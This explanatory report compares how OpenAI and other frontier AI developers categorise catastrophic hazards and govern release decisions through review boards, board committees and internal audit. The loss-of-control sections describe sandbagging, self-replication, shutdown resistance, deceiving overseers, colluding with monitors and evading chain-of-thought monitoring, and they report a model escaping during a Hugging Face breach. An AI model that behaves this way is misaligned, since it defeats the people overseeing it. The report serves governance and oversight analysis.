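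Engineers can test a model's hacking abilities more directly than biologists can test its biological ones. They can have the model try to break into an isolated system, whereas no responsible company would make a pathogen to see whether it worked. This realism makes the test itself hazardous, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Staff must still extrapolate from test results, because nobody can lawfully attack a sample of the world's power grids to confirm that a model could get through their defences. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it could not rule that out.

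Reviewing cyber risk requires both people who attack systems professionally and people who defend them. In December 2025 OpenAI announced a Frontier Risk Council to bring experienced defenders into close contact with its teams, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (2025). Within the company, questions about cyber risk go to the cyber lead. They also concern OpenAI's security staff, because the threat model for Critical capability includes attacks on OpenAI's infrastructure.

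### AI self-improvement

Models that accelerate AI research are a hazard because new capabilities may arrive before anyone has reviewed the previous ones. OpenAI warns that its oversight practices could then no longer be enough to identify new risks.

OpenAI's High threshold compares the model to an engineering assistant. The Critical threshold above it has two alternative indicators. One, intended to give early warning, is an AI agent that performs research at a superhuman level. The other is a generational improvement in models, such as the jump from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, achieved in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with the faster pace lasting several months. OpenAI gives the example of four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

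The speed indicator is easier to verify but much less useful as a warning, because by the time staff had confirmed several months of fivefold acceleration, they might already have trained several generations of stronger models. The early indicator avoids this delay but requires someone to judge what counts as superhuman research.

The relevant experts are the company's own researchers, who can compare work with and without the model. They also have an interest in keeping a tool that makes them more productive, so their reports need checking against records of completed work. OpenAI has a separate lead for this area, but the decision about full automation is not one for a test team alone. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening and should not be pursued until it could be done safely. It added that the decision must depend on "informed democratic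 choices", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no single Tracked Category for it. OpenAI used to track "Model Autonomy", but in 2025 it gave self-improvement its own category and moved the other parts to the Research Categories because it considered their threat models too immature.

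| Research Category | The ability in question | OpenAI's potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carrying out a long series of actions, enough for a severe attack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category |
| Sandbagging | Performing differently in tests from how it performs in real use | Find a test method that overcomes it, or assume a cautious upper limit on ability |
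| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources | Turn this into a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceiving overseers, colluding with monitoring models or sabotaging protective code | Require safeguards that withstand the behaviour, if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category |

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 recombines these abilities in one set of tiers. A Tier 1 model can complete multi-step tasks and may deceive in narrow situations where testers prompt it to. A Tier 2 model does sustained work at about the level of a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes as it works). A Tier 3 model surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is evading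 control. OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

Unlike a simple knowledge test, testing here must show what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for harm, as well as what it can do. The model may also behave differently if it recognises the test. OpenAI therefore also measures "monitorability", which is how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves the plan out.

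This work needs alignment researchers and people who can read training records, since a biologist or a penetration tester would not know what to look for. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, is examining whether OpenAI's training rewarded subversion and whether strong tests can provoke it. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will also look for attempts at subversion during internal use and check whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind them.

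### Nuclear and radiological weapons

An AI company can test whether its model refuses to help build a nuclear weapon, but it has much more trouble testing whether the model's help would work. A tester without classified knowledge may not be able to tell a sound design from a plausible but flawed one, and a tester with that knowledge cannot record the correct answers in ordinary company files.

OpenAI says that it builds safeguards against high-risk requests about weapons and tests whether its models refuse them. It leaves the assessment of the models' underlying capability to American national security officials. Testing that capability requires a classified setting and experts with security clearance who know how weapons programmes work. If a model could meaningfully help someone create a radiological threat or speed up a nuclear programme undetected, OpenAI plans to strengthen its safeguards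 in consultation with the government, taking into account the handling of classified information.

The Frontier Governance Framework puts nuclear and radiological dangers in the same category as biological and chemical ones. But the category's two higher tiers describe only biological and chemical abilities, so a model could become a serious nuclear hazard without fitting either description. OpenAI says it is still developing threat models for nuclear and radiological risks.

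Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so some of the barriers to building a nuclear bomb do not protect against them. OpenAI has nevertheless prioritized research on nuclear risks because it expects nuclear weapons to have worse consequences, and it uses that research to inform its approach to radiological weapons.

### Manipulation and persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework had a separate category for persuasion, with a Critical threshold. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) summarized the change as OpenAI no longer seeing mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI cited its definition of severe harm and argued that many of the problems needed solutions across society.

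The decision is understandable under the five criteria. A campaign of false messages might change an election over months, without a single moment when thousands of people are hurt. Societies also have some ways to repair the damage, such as exposing the campaign and holding later elections, though these may not always work. But a campaign that provoked mass violence would fit the framework's definition quite well.

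*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on LessWrong, objects that OpenAI did not keep persuasion even as a Research Category. It accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but denies that this excuses the company. The objection is convincing because OpenAI created the Research Categories for hazards that fail the criteria but still deserve study. OpenAI included nuclear risk in them but left out persuasion, although its policy on model behavior still covers political manipulation.

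Thirteen months later, OpenAI listed harmful manipulation alongside cyber, weapons and loss of control in its Frontier Governance Framework. The definition covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to distort public opinion. The document also sets a lower threshold for severity than the Preparedness Framework, which requires harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The lower threshold includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

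The return of manipulation is only partial. It has no tiers, and OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and prefers to monitor for campaigns after deployment instead of testing models beforehand. There are decent reasons for this, since persuasion depends on the audience and on how many people receive a message, which a laboratory test can reproduce only crudely. But monitoring after deployment cannot stop a release, and a reviewer worried about manipulation would have no threshold to cite. Useful tests would need psychologists and specialists in influence operations, along with ordinary people as subjects.

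### How Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI divide the hazards

The clearest side-by-side record is METR's comparison of December 2025. Its entries for three other developers appear below beside OpenAI's two frameworks.

| Hazard | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic, RSP 2.2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Tracked | Tiers | Listed | Listed | Under malicious use |
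| Nuclear and radiological | Research | Listed, without specific higher tiers | Listed | Listed | Under malicious use |
| Cyber | Tracked | Tiers | Listed | Listed | Under malicious use |
| Self-improvement or automated AI research | Tracked | Under loss of control | Listed | Listed | Not listed separately |
| Loss of control or misalignment | Research, in several parts | Exploratory tiers | Not listed separately | Listed | Listed |
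| Manipulation | Handled elsewhere | Listed, without tiers | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |

Google DeepMind names the widest set of hazards and divides its thresholds into misuse, machine learning research and misalignment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an advocacy group's comparison of developers' safety practices, credits the company with adding manipulation and misalignment to its framework. It also recommends that OpenAI make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable.

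xAI, the developer of the Grok models, uses just two broad groups, malicious use and loss of control, and relies more heavily than most on numerical benchmarks. Broad groups leave fewer gaps between categories. They also put a biological weapon and a computer virus under one heading, even though the company still needs different people to test for them. A fixed score gives reviewers less room to argue away a bad result, but it protects people only if the benchmark tracks the danger.

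Anthropic has since changed the structure of its policy as well as its list. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy matched each capability level with required protections, called AI Safety Levels. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It centres on a safety roadmap and Risk Reports, and has notes on the old levels in an appendix. Anthropic limited the first Risk Report to a few especially salient catastrophic risks and assessed them together, considering both what its models could do and the measures in place against each risk. A single report makes it easier to notice when one weakness affects several hazards, but the company that writes it also chooses which hazards to include.

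Naming hazard categories matters less if no one is responsible for each one. Every version of Anthropic's policy up to 2.2 committed the company to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, but that role covers the whole policy rather than a particular hazard. OpenAI lists a Head of Preparedness, a Head of Safety Systems and a Chief Information Security Officer among those who may propose changes to its Frontier Governance Framework. METR found accountability provisions in all twelve policies it compared, including those of Google DeepMind and xAI. General provisions like these can still leave staff unsure whom to contact about a specific hazard, such as a radiological one.

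### Hazards that cross categories

Some of the worst cases require both hacking skill and the ability to work through a long task without help. If a model completes each step of a 20-step cyberattack with 90% reliability, the steps are independent, and a single failure ends the attack, it finishes about 12% of its attempts (0.9^20). At 99% reliability per step, it finishes about 82%. The model can make this gain by getting better at long tasks, even if its best hacking technique hasn't improved.

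The calculation is crude because a real model can retry a failed step and an alert defender can stop an attack early. But it shows how the danger could rise sharply while a cyber reviewer who examines separate skills and an autonomy reviewer who examines ordinary office tasks each report modest progress.

OpenAI explicitly calls for safeguards against misalignment as well as misuse when a model reaches High capability in cyber. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, criticizes the framework for applying this requirement only to cyber.

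The complaint is mostly right, though the framework is not quite consistent. Under long-range autonomy, OpenAI proposes a misalignment report for a model that is High or Critical in *any* Tracked Category. But it lists this report as a potential response, whereas the safeguards in the cyber category are firmer guidelines. This leaves a gap for self-improvement, where the specific guideline at the High level calls only for security controls, even though a model that helps write training code for its successors has obvious opportunities to insert a flaw.

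OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology includes autonomy. A model meets it if it can run the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention, so the biology reviewers must consider autonomy whether or not another team does.

Manipulation is less closely linked to the other hazards. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering, or tricking people into giving up access or information. A model with only average technical skill might still get into a network by persuading an employee to reset a password. Cyber reviewers could count that as part of an attack, but they would have to test for it themselves because the Preparedness Framework no longer has a separate category for persuasion.

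A category that combines abilities can still leave gaps. The loss-of-control tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework merge working ability with the ability to evade detection, so a model that evades monitors very well but performs poorly on long projects fits neither Tier 1 nor Tier 2. Reviewers would do better to record the abilities separately and then ask what someone could do with both. Google DeepMind's separate thresholds for misuse and misalignment make it easier to record them separately, but someone still has to assess the abilities together.

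Developers can also tie a safeguard to a model's general ability, whatever the hazard. After the July breach, OpenAI began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model. The new monitoring system samples every token and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It requires roughly 20% extra computing.

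That rule's main attraction is that it doesn't depend on a reviewer choosing the right category. But a company would not apply every safeguard this way. A fifth more computing may be acceptable for one monitor, but several such measures would soon become expensive, and many would protect against abilities the model lacked.

### One central team or separate specialists

For several years, OpenAI had a Preparedness team that worked across the different hazards. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described the team's work as identifying, forecasting and quantifying frontier capabilities and potential catastrophic risks. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had reportedly taken over areas such as biology and cyber. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining'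 process* linked the change to OpenAI's preparations to sell shares to the public.

"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said in a statement also quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

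The two accounts overlap more than the denial suggests. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that neither side disputes that OpenAI assigned separate leaders to separate hazards. They disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists above or around those leaders. The Next Web also admitted that it should have sought OpenAI's comment before publishing its original article, which relied on the *Financial Times*. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web updated the article on 18 August. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

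The best argument for a central team is that someone needs to see all the hazards together. A biology specialist inside a product group may never hear that the same model has learned to evade monitoring. A central team can compare the cases, apply a consistent standard of evidence and notice hazards that nobody is responsible for. It is also under less pressure to release the model. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most frontier developers keep assessment teams separate from development teams, and it warns that diffuse responsibility can leave nobody accountable.

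Specialists in separate teams have the advantage of knowing the system they assess. An engineer who works on a model every day may notice an unexpected ability long before a report reaches a central office, and can fix a weak safeguard without negotiating with another department. The Next Web adds that a central function can become a place where staff file warnings that nobody acts on. Expertise matters more as models approach the higher thresholds, where a generalist may not understand why a result is alarming.

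The events of 2026 do not settle the argument. According to the *Financial Times*' timeline, the central team still existed when OpenAI's model breached Hugging Face, so having one did not guarantee that someone would turn on the monitoring. OpenAI later slowed work on Astra in August, after the reported change, so the new arrangement did not prevent caution. Nobody outside the company can say how much the team's structure affected either outcome.

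A company could place specialists close to the models and still make one senior person, outside the product teams, responsible for combined hazards and for any hazard that has no owner. OpenAI's arrangement may already work this way if Jain has that responsibility and enough staff. The three areas in the company's statement are the same as its three Tracked Categories. The statement mentions no lead for nuclear risk, for manipulation or for the parts of loss of control that lie outside self-improvement. A short reply to journalists need not list every post, but these hazards would benefit most from an explicit owner.

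## Who sits on the boards and what they can decide

However a company divides its specialists, their findings go to a few people who approve or reject a release. At most large developers, those people are executives. A review board advises them, and directors above them can intervene. How much the review board's advice counts depends largely on who appointed its members and what happens when the chief executive disagrees with them.

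### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI set out the SAG's powers in Appendix B of the 2025 Preparedness Framework. "Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the members and the chair. Members serve one-year terms, and leadership can reappoint them. OpenAI expects the chair's role to rotate.

The SAG assesses the model's capabilities and the residual risk for every deployment the framework covers, then sends leadership a recommendation with its reasons. It can first ask for more tests or an independent expert's opinion. The group also approves the threat models behind the capability thresholds and reviews proposed changes to the framework. Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to release a model and accept the residual risk.

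OpenAI added that leadership can decide without the SAG's participation, because the group cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by dragging out its deliberations. This clause applies outside emergencies too, so the chief executive could use it to launch a model as well as to withdraw one. Leadership should be able to switch off a released model immediately if, for example, it starts helping people attack hospitals. The framework already has a fast track for such emergencies, in which the SAG handles a report urgently and its chair works with leadership on an immediate response. OpenAI could have let leadership act alone only to stop or restrict a model, which would have allowed a quick shutdown without weakening the review of launches.

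The chair makes any final decision the SAG needs, and OpenAI describes no vote in the appendix. The group may therefore lack the protection that a majority vote gives against one member's mistake. If the chair listens to the others but follows his or her own view, the SAG is only as reliable as its chair. A good chair will give weight to the others' views, but that depends on the chair's habits rather than on a rule.

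The short terms also give management some quiet influence, because it can wait a few months and replace a member it finds troublesome instead of dismissing them. OpenAI says the terms are meant to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. That is a reasonable aim, but it would apply equally well if someone other than leadership made the appointments.

OpenAI's framework describes the SAG's members as leaders from across the company, without naming them or giving their number. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls them internal safety leaders. The two descriptions could refer to quite different groups. A head of product would fit the first but not the second, and would probably have a stake in the launch date.

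Appendix B was still current in May 2026, when OpenAI referred readers of its Frontier Governance Framework to it for details on how the company governs deployment. The rewrite announced in August could change the arrangement, but the changes reported in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* concern monitoring, earlier safeguards and more computing power for studying how models reason, rather than who decides.

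### The committee that oversees OpenAI's decisions

OpenAI's directors set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. Its first members, according to OpenAI (2024), were the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, along with Sam Altman, the chief executive. They had 90 days to produce recommendations for the full board. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. Altman's membership meant that he helped oversee his own decisions. He left in September 2024, when OpenAI turned the SSC into an independent committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

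Under Appendix B, the SSC can see how the company makes decisions, review those decisions, and require reports from leadership. The board of directors can overrule the chief executive by reversing a decision or ordering a different course. OpenAI did not say that the SSC must approve each release in advance, so a launch goes ahead unless the directors intervene. They need to hear about a problem early enough to do so, particularly if the company plans to publish a model's weights.

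OpenAI wrote the appendix before it reorganised in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC, and the SSC belongs to the Foundation's board. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the reorganisation, and in the resulting commitments OpenAI agreed that the SSC could require further safeguards and even halt a release that met the company's own risk thresholds. On paper, this gives the SSC more power than the SAG, which can only advise.

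The most recent appointee is Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported on 9 September that he would join the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation confirms his seat on its own board and on the SSC, but says he will only be a non-voting observer on the company's board. He can listen and ask questions when the company's directors discuss a launch, but he can vote only at the Foundation.

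Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government body that evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, but the government loses the help of an experienced evaluator. He brings the SSC technical knowledge that few company directors have, so the committee may now be able to tell when a test result is weak without asking the staff who produced it.

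### How other developers divide the decision

Anthropic gives much of the work to one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 2.2 of its RSP, from May 2025, that officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model had reached a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. A founder knows the models well and is hard to ignore in a meeting, but he also has a large stake in the company's success.

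Anthropic's outside check is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove some of the company's directors (Schuett, 2023, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*). The trust's power over releases is indirect. Trustees who disliked a release could choose different directors, who could then replace the chief executive, but by then the model would probably have been on sale for months.

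Version 3.0 of the RSP gave the Trust a more direct role in some cases. GovAI explains that the board and the Trust must both approve a decision to go ahead if it rests partly on marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to that already created by other developers. Requiring a second opinion here is sensible because "our competitors are doing it anyway" can justify almost any release, and it is most persuasive to people who already want to go ahead. However, the rule could fail if staff present a decision as resting on the model's own safety when their competitors' actions were what persuaded them.

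Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council was mostly concerned with upholding the company's AI principles, according to Schuett. Its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with risks from more powerful systems. In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind had "appropriate" governance bodies approve safety plans, and in February 2025 it listed both councils and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples. This flexibility lets the company match a problem to the people best able to judge it, but it also makes it hard to know in advance which council could refuse a release, or what would happen if two of them disagreed.

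All the policies METR compared provide for accountability, but companies differ considerably in whom they hold accountable. Under its 2025 framework, Microsoft sent a recommendation on each high-risk model to the executive officers in charge of its AI governance, or their delegates, who made the final decision. At Meta, a "leadership team" could approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Amazon staff who found that a model exceeded a threshold had to report it to the senior vice president responsible for the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers, and senior leadership then decided what to do. xAI planned to appoint "risk owners", each responsible for reducing a particular danger.

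The table uses the 2025 frameworks for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI. These companies revise their policies often, so some details may have changed.

| Developer | Who appoints | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overturn | Not stated in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or delegate appoints the SAG | SAG | Chief executive or delegate | Board of directors; SSC can halt a release | SAG's members, size and any voting rule |
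| Anthropic | Company appoints the officer; Trust elects some directors | Safety staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust must also approve some decisions | Board of directors | How the board and Trust vote on a release |
| Google DeepMind | Not stated | Safety and research staff | One or more governance councils | Not stated | Which council has the last word |
| Microsoft | Not stated | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or delegates | Board oversight | The officers' names |
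| Meta | Not stated | Research, product and other reviewers | A leadership team | Not stated | Who is on the team |
| Amazon | Members serve because of their jobs | Evaluation staff | Senior leadership | Not stated | How leaders settle a disagreement |
| xAI | Company names the risk owners | Not stated | Risk owners handle each danger | Not stated | Who decides on a release as a whole |

Nearly every decision in the table belongs to executives or to groups that executives can influence. An advantage of Amazon's arrangement is that the three people who receive the result include the head of security, who is accountable for a theft or a breach and has less reason than the product's own vice president to hope that the result is wrong.

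*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment, grades twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Risk governance is one of its four main areas, alongside finding, analysing and treating risks. A study like this can show what a company has promised, which is useful now that lawmakers rely on these documents. But a company could score well for describing a powerful committee even if that committee never rejects anything.

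### Choices in designing a board

Schuett and colleagues (2023) divide the design of an AI ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision rules and resources. They wrote mostly about boards that advise on a company's general conduct, but a capability review board faces the same choices.

A board might advise the directors, oversee releases and publications, help assess risks, review the company's risk management, interpret its principles or receive complaints from whistleblowers. A company could give all six jobs to one board, but product teams may assess risks less carefully if they know the board will check their work. That is particularly dangerous if the board has time only for a quick look, because then nobody has examined the risk properly. Schuett and colleagues suggest telling other teams plainly how much the board will check.

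A board's legal structure largely determines what it can enforce. The members of an internal board are employees, so they understand how the company works and can learn things by talking to colleagues, but management can disband the board at any time. An external board is a separate organisation with a contract. The contract can make the board's decisions binding, but a company that ignores them faces only a claim for breach of contract and perhaps a penalty. A penalty of a few million dollars would hardly deter a company that expected to earn billions from a launch.

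Meta's Oversight Board was the only ethics board Schuett and colleagues found that could make binding decisions. Meta funds a trust several years in advance, the trust funds a company, and the company hires the board's members. The annual budget was $20 million. This structure makes it harder for Meta to punish members for an unwelcome ruling, whereas a board that must ask for money each year has a reason to avoid displeasing the company. A wrong ruling on a social media post would harm Meta much less than cancelling a new model, which may explain why Meta was willing to make the board's decisions binding.

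Disputed appointments can end a board before it starts work. Google announced its eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in 2019, employees petitioned against two of the members, and Google shut the council down a week after announcing it. Schuett and colleagues recommend that a formation committee with enough time and knowledge choose the first members, and that the board choose later ones itself. They add that companies should never be able to remove a member for a decision on the merits. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms and can renew twice, for up to nine years in total. SAG members need management's approval to continue after one year.

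Small differences in voting rules also matter. If a board of ten can meet with six members present and decides by a majority of those in the room, four people can approve a release that the other six would have opposed. Requiring six votes from the full board would prevent this, but it would also let a few absent members block any decision. Schuett and colleagues warn that demanding too large a majority biases a board towards inaction, and that a board that cannot call its own urgent meetings will respond badly to emergencies.

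How much a board can review also depends on its members' time and information. Axon's ethics board held two official meetings a year, with informal contact in between, and Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting. A board like that could review a policy on drones but could not follow a model through weeks of testing. Full-time members could, but people with the right knowledge usually have other jobs, often at the companies under review.

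### Owning, overseeing and auditing a risk

A company can have an excellent review board and still not know whether the reviews work. Schuett argues that AI developers should address this as banks and other large companies do, with an internal audit team that reports to the directors instead of to management.

His argument uses the Three Lines Model, a scheme from the Institute of Internal Auditors for dividing up responsibility. The people who build and sell a product own its risks. Others, such as a risk or compliance team, oversee those risks by helping and challenging the owners. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs. They don't run any part of the operation, because they would then be checking their own work.

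If a new model gives useful answers to dangerous biology questions, the team that trained it must fix the problem. A safety team oversees the fix and might reject it because simply rewording a question gets around the model's refusals. The auditor then asks whether the safety team's test covered enough rewordings, whether anyone changed the pass mark after seeing the result, and whether the safety team was free to reject the fix. The auditor doesn't decide whether the model is safe enough to release.

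Directors need this help because most of them work part-time and learn about the company from the executives they oversee. A chief risk officer can tell them how large a risk is, and a head of internal audit can tell them how far to trust that report. Schuett gives several reasons why a developer's test results might deserve less trust than they get. Staff may never have tested for a particular ability, and laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The people who built the model often run the tests, so they may play down bad news without realising it. A test that looks only at behaviour could also fail if the model learned to deceive its testers.

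An auditor could examine how staff choose which tests to run and sit in when they discuss the results. The auditor could also try to predict later results from early ones to see how well the tests generalise. Schuett also suggests auditing the promises that companies make in their safety policies. A pause is very expensive for a developer, so everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate and the pause unnecessary. Auditors could interview staff and read the documents to find out whether a review was serious or a formality.

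The SAG is mainly an overseer in this scheme, but OpenAI has also given it some of an auditor's work. The group approves the threat models, judges each deployment against them, and is responsible for whether the company implements and follows the framework properly. If the SAG approved a poor threat model, it would be the wrong body to discover the mistake. The SSC could discover it, but the directors on that committee would need their own staff to investigate.

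Schuett found no sign in public information that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind had an internal audit function for these risks, though he acknowledged that they might have one under another name. Microsoft, however, put its 2025 framework under the company's ordinary internal audit, which gives it at least a way to do this kind of check.

The evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that link it to stronger internal controls, better fraud prevention and better financial results. These are associations, and well-run companies may be more likely to hire good auditors. Fraud is also easier to audit than AI, because accountants broadly agree on what correct accounts look like, but there is no agreed method for auditing a test of deception. Few people know both auditing and AI, so Schuett would train some auditors in AI and some AI specialists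 in auditing.

Audits also take time. OpenAI spent six months studying GPT-4's risks before releasing it, and Schuett estimates that an auditor who found serious flaws in that work could have delayed the release by weeks or months. He thinks such a delay could be in a developer's own interest. After Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell 9%, cutting its market value by about $100 billion. That example supports careful product testing more than auditing, but it is reasonable to compare the cost of a delay with a loss like Alphabet's.

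A more serious weakness is that managers can win over auditors informally, for instance by controlling who gets promoted, so Schuett considers outside auditors necessary as well. However, directors who receive many reports with different terms and conclusions can develop what auditors call assurance fatigue and read none of them carefully.

### Insiders with access and outsiders with a veto

The strongest argument for a board of insiders like the SAG is that its members know what is happening at the company. OpenAI took only a day to go public with its August warning about Astra, and an external board that met twice a year would have been no help. Insiders also know which engineer to ask about an odd result, and colleagues may share doubts with them that they would never put in a report to strangers.

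Board members who work for the company depend on management for their seats, their pay and their next job. Schuett and colleagues note that members of internal boards find it harder to take an adversarial role and have less protection if they recommend something unpopular. Independent members are freer to make unpopular recommendations, but they learn mainly what the company tells them. A company can mislead them without lying, by sending a bad result late or placing it near the end of a 200-page document.

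A made-up example shows the trade-off between access and independence. Suppose insiders notice 90% of dangerous flaws before a release, raise 60% of those they notice, and persuade management to stop the release in 70% of the cases they raise. They stop about 38% of dangerous releases (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7). Suppose outsiders with a veto notice only 40% of the flaws but block the release in 95% of those cases. They also stop about 38%, so their greater independence makes up for their poorer access.

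A company that uses both groups should do better, but how much better depends on how the outsiders get their information. If they find flaws independently of the insiders, the two groups together stop about 61% of dangerous releases. If they learn only about flaws that the insiders have already raised, the total cannot exceed 54%, because the insiders miss or keep quiet about the rest. This is a better argument for internal audit, and for letting staff go directly to directors, than for adding more directors.

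OpenAI's history shows what can happen when directors have great power but poor information. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Schuett recounts that board members reportedly felt Altman had withheld important information and even lied to them. After employee objections and a public outcry, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Schuett adds that many details were not public when he wrote, and that nobody can say whether internal audit would have changed the outcome. Still, an independent record of what Altman had told the directors would have put them in a much stronger position.

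Supporters of executive control can fairly reply that outsiders also block releases for poor reasons. A director may misunderstand a test, worry about embarrassment or find it safer to refuse, since critics rarely blame anyone for withholding a useful model. Giving an independent committee only the power to delay could limit this damage. The committee might be allowed to hold a release for 30 days if it gave written reasons, but need a vote of the full board to hold it longer. If the objection was correct, staff would have time to produce evidence that could persuade the other directors, and a mistaken objection would delay the release by only a month.

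OpenAI's structure is fairly close to this on paper, since the SAG has the access and the SSC has the authority. Its weak point is the connection between them, because the SAG sends its recommendations to leadership, and Appendix B entitles the SSC to ask leadership for reports. OpenAI could strengthen this connection with little effort by sending each recommendation to the SSC at the same time as to leadership, before the chief executive has decided.

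### Staff dissent and overruled advice

Employees are often the only people who know that a review has gone wrong. Under the Preparedness Framework, any OpenAI employee can use the company's Raising Concerns Policy to report a possible violation or a concern about how the company implements the framework. OpenAI promises to track and investigate these reports and to take corrective action if they prove correct.

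This channel suits complaints about broken rules better than complaints about leadership's judgment. An employee who sees a team skip a required test has a clear violation to report. But the framework allows leadership to reject the SAG's advice, so an employee who thinks the chief executive was wrong to do so has no such violation to point to. That employee could still complain about implementation, but the investigator might reasonably conclude that everyone had followed the rules.

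Anthropic committed in its May 2025 policy to let staff report noncompliance anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Since the officer also helped make the decisions, Anthropic planned a separate route to the board of directors for complaints about the officer's conduct. Anonymity is valuable but imperfect, because if only four people attended the meeting where a test result was discussed, a detailed complaint will point to one of them.

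Schuett and colleagues suggest that a review board could be the contact for whistleblowers, who might trust it more than they trust their managers. They want at least one member to have experience with such cases, because a clumsy response can expose the whistleblower. Their suggestion works much better if the board has independent members, because an engineer whose research lead has threatened to fire her would have little reason to confide in a group that the chief executive appointed.

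The clearest documented case of a company overriding its reviewers comes from Axon. In their June 2022 resignation statement, the departing members of its ethics board said that a majority of the board had voted the month before against even a limited trial of taser-equipped drones with police. Axon announced its plan to use the drones in schools anyway, and paused the project only after the members resigned. Resigning had more effect than the board's advice, but members could threaten it only once because leaving ended the board's usefulness.

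In the dispute over Bing's trial in India, Microsoft allegedly went ahead without the joint Deployment Safety Board's clearance, which is different from hearing a board's advice and rejecting it. Outsiders would have difficulty detecting whether OpenAI had rejected the SAG's advice, because the company promises to publish its reasons for major deployment decisions but not the SAG's recommendations.

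Pauses are no easier to interpret. The Free Press Journal reports that in August OpenAI kept a significant number of research workloads connected with Astra and cybersecurity on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. The decision might have started with the SAG, the security team or Altman, and each possibility would suggest something different about who has influence.

Unlike the public, OpenAI's employees can request a summary of the SAG's recommendation and compare it with what the company did. OpenAI could give outsiders some of this information by publishing each year how often leadership departed from the SAG's advice, and in which direction, without revealing anything about how to build a weapon. Leadership might have good reasons for some departures, including those where it was more cautious than the SAG, but the SSC and the public would know to ask for them.

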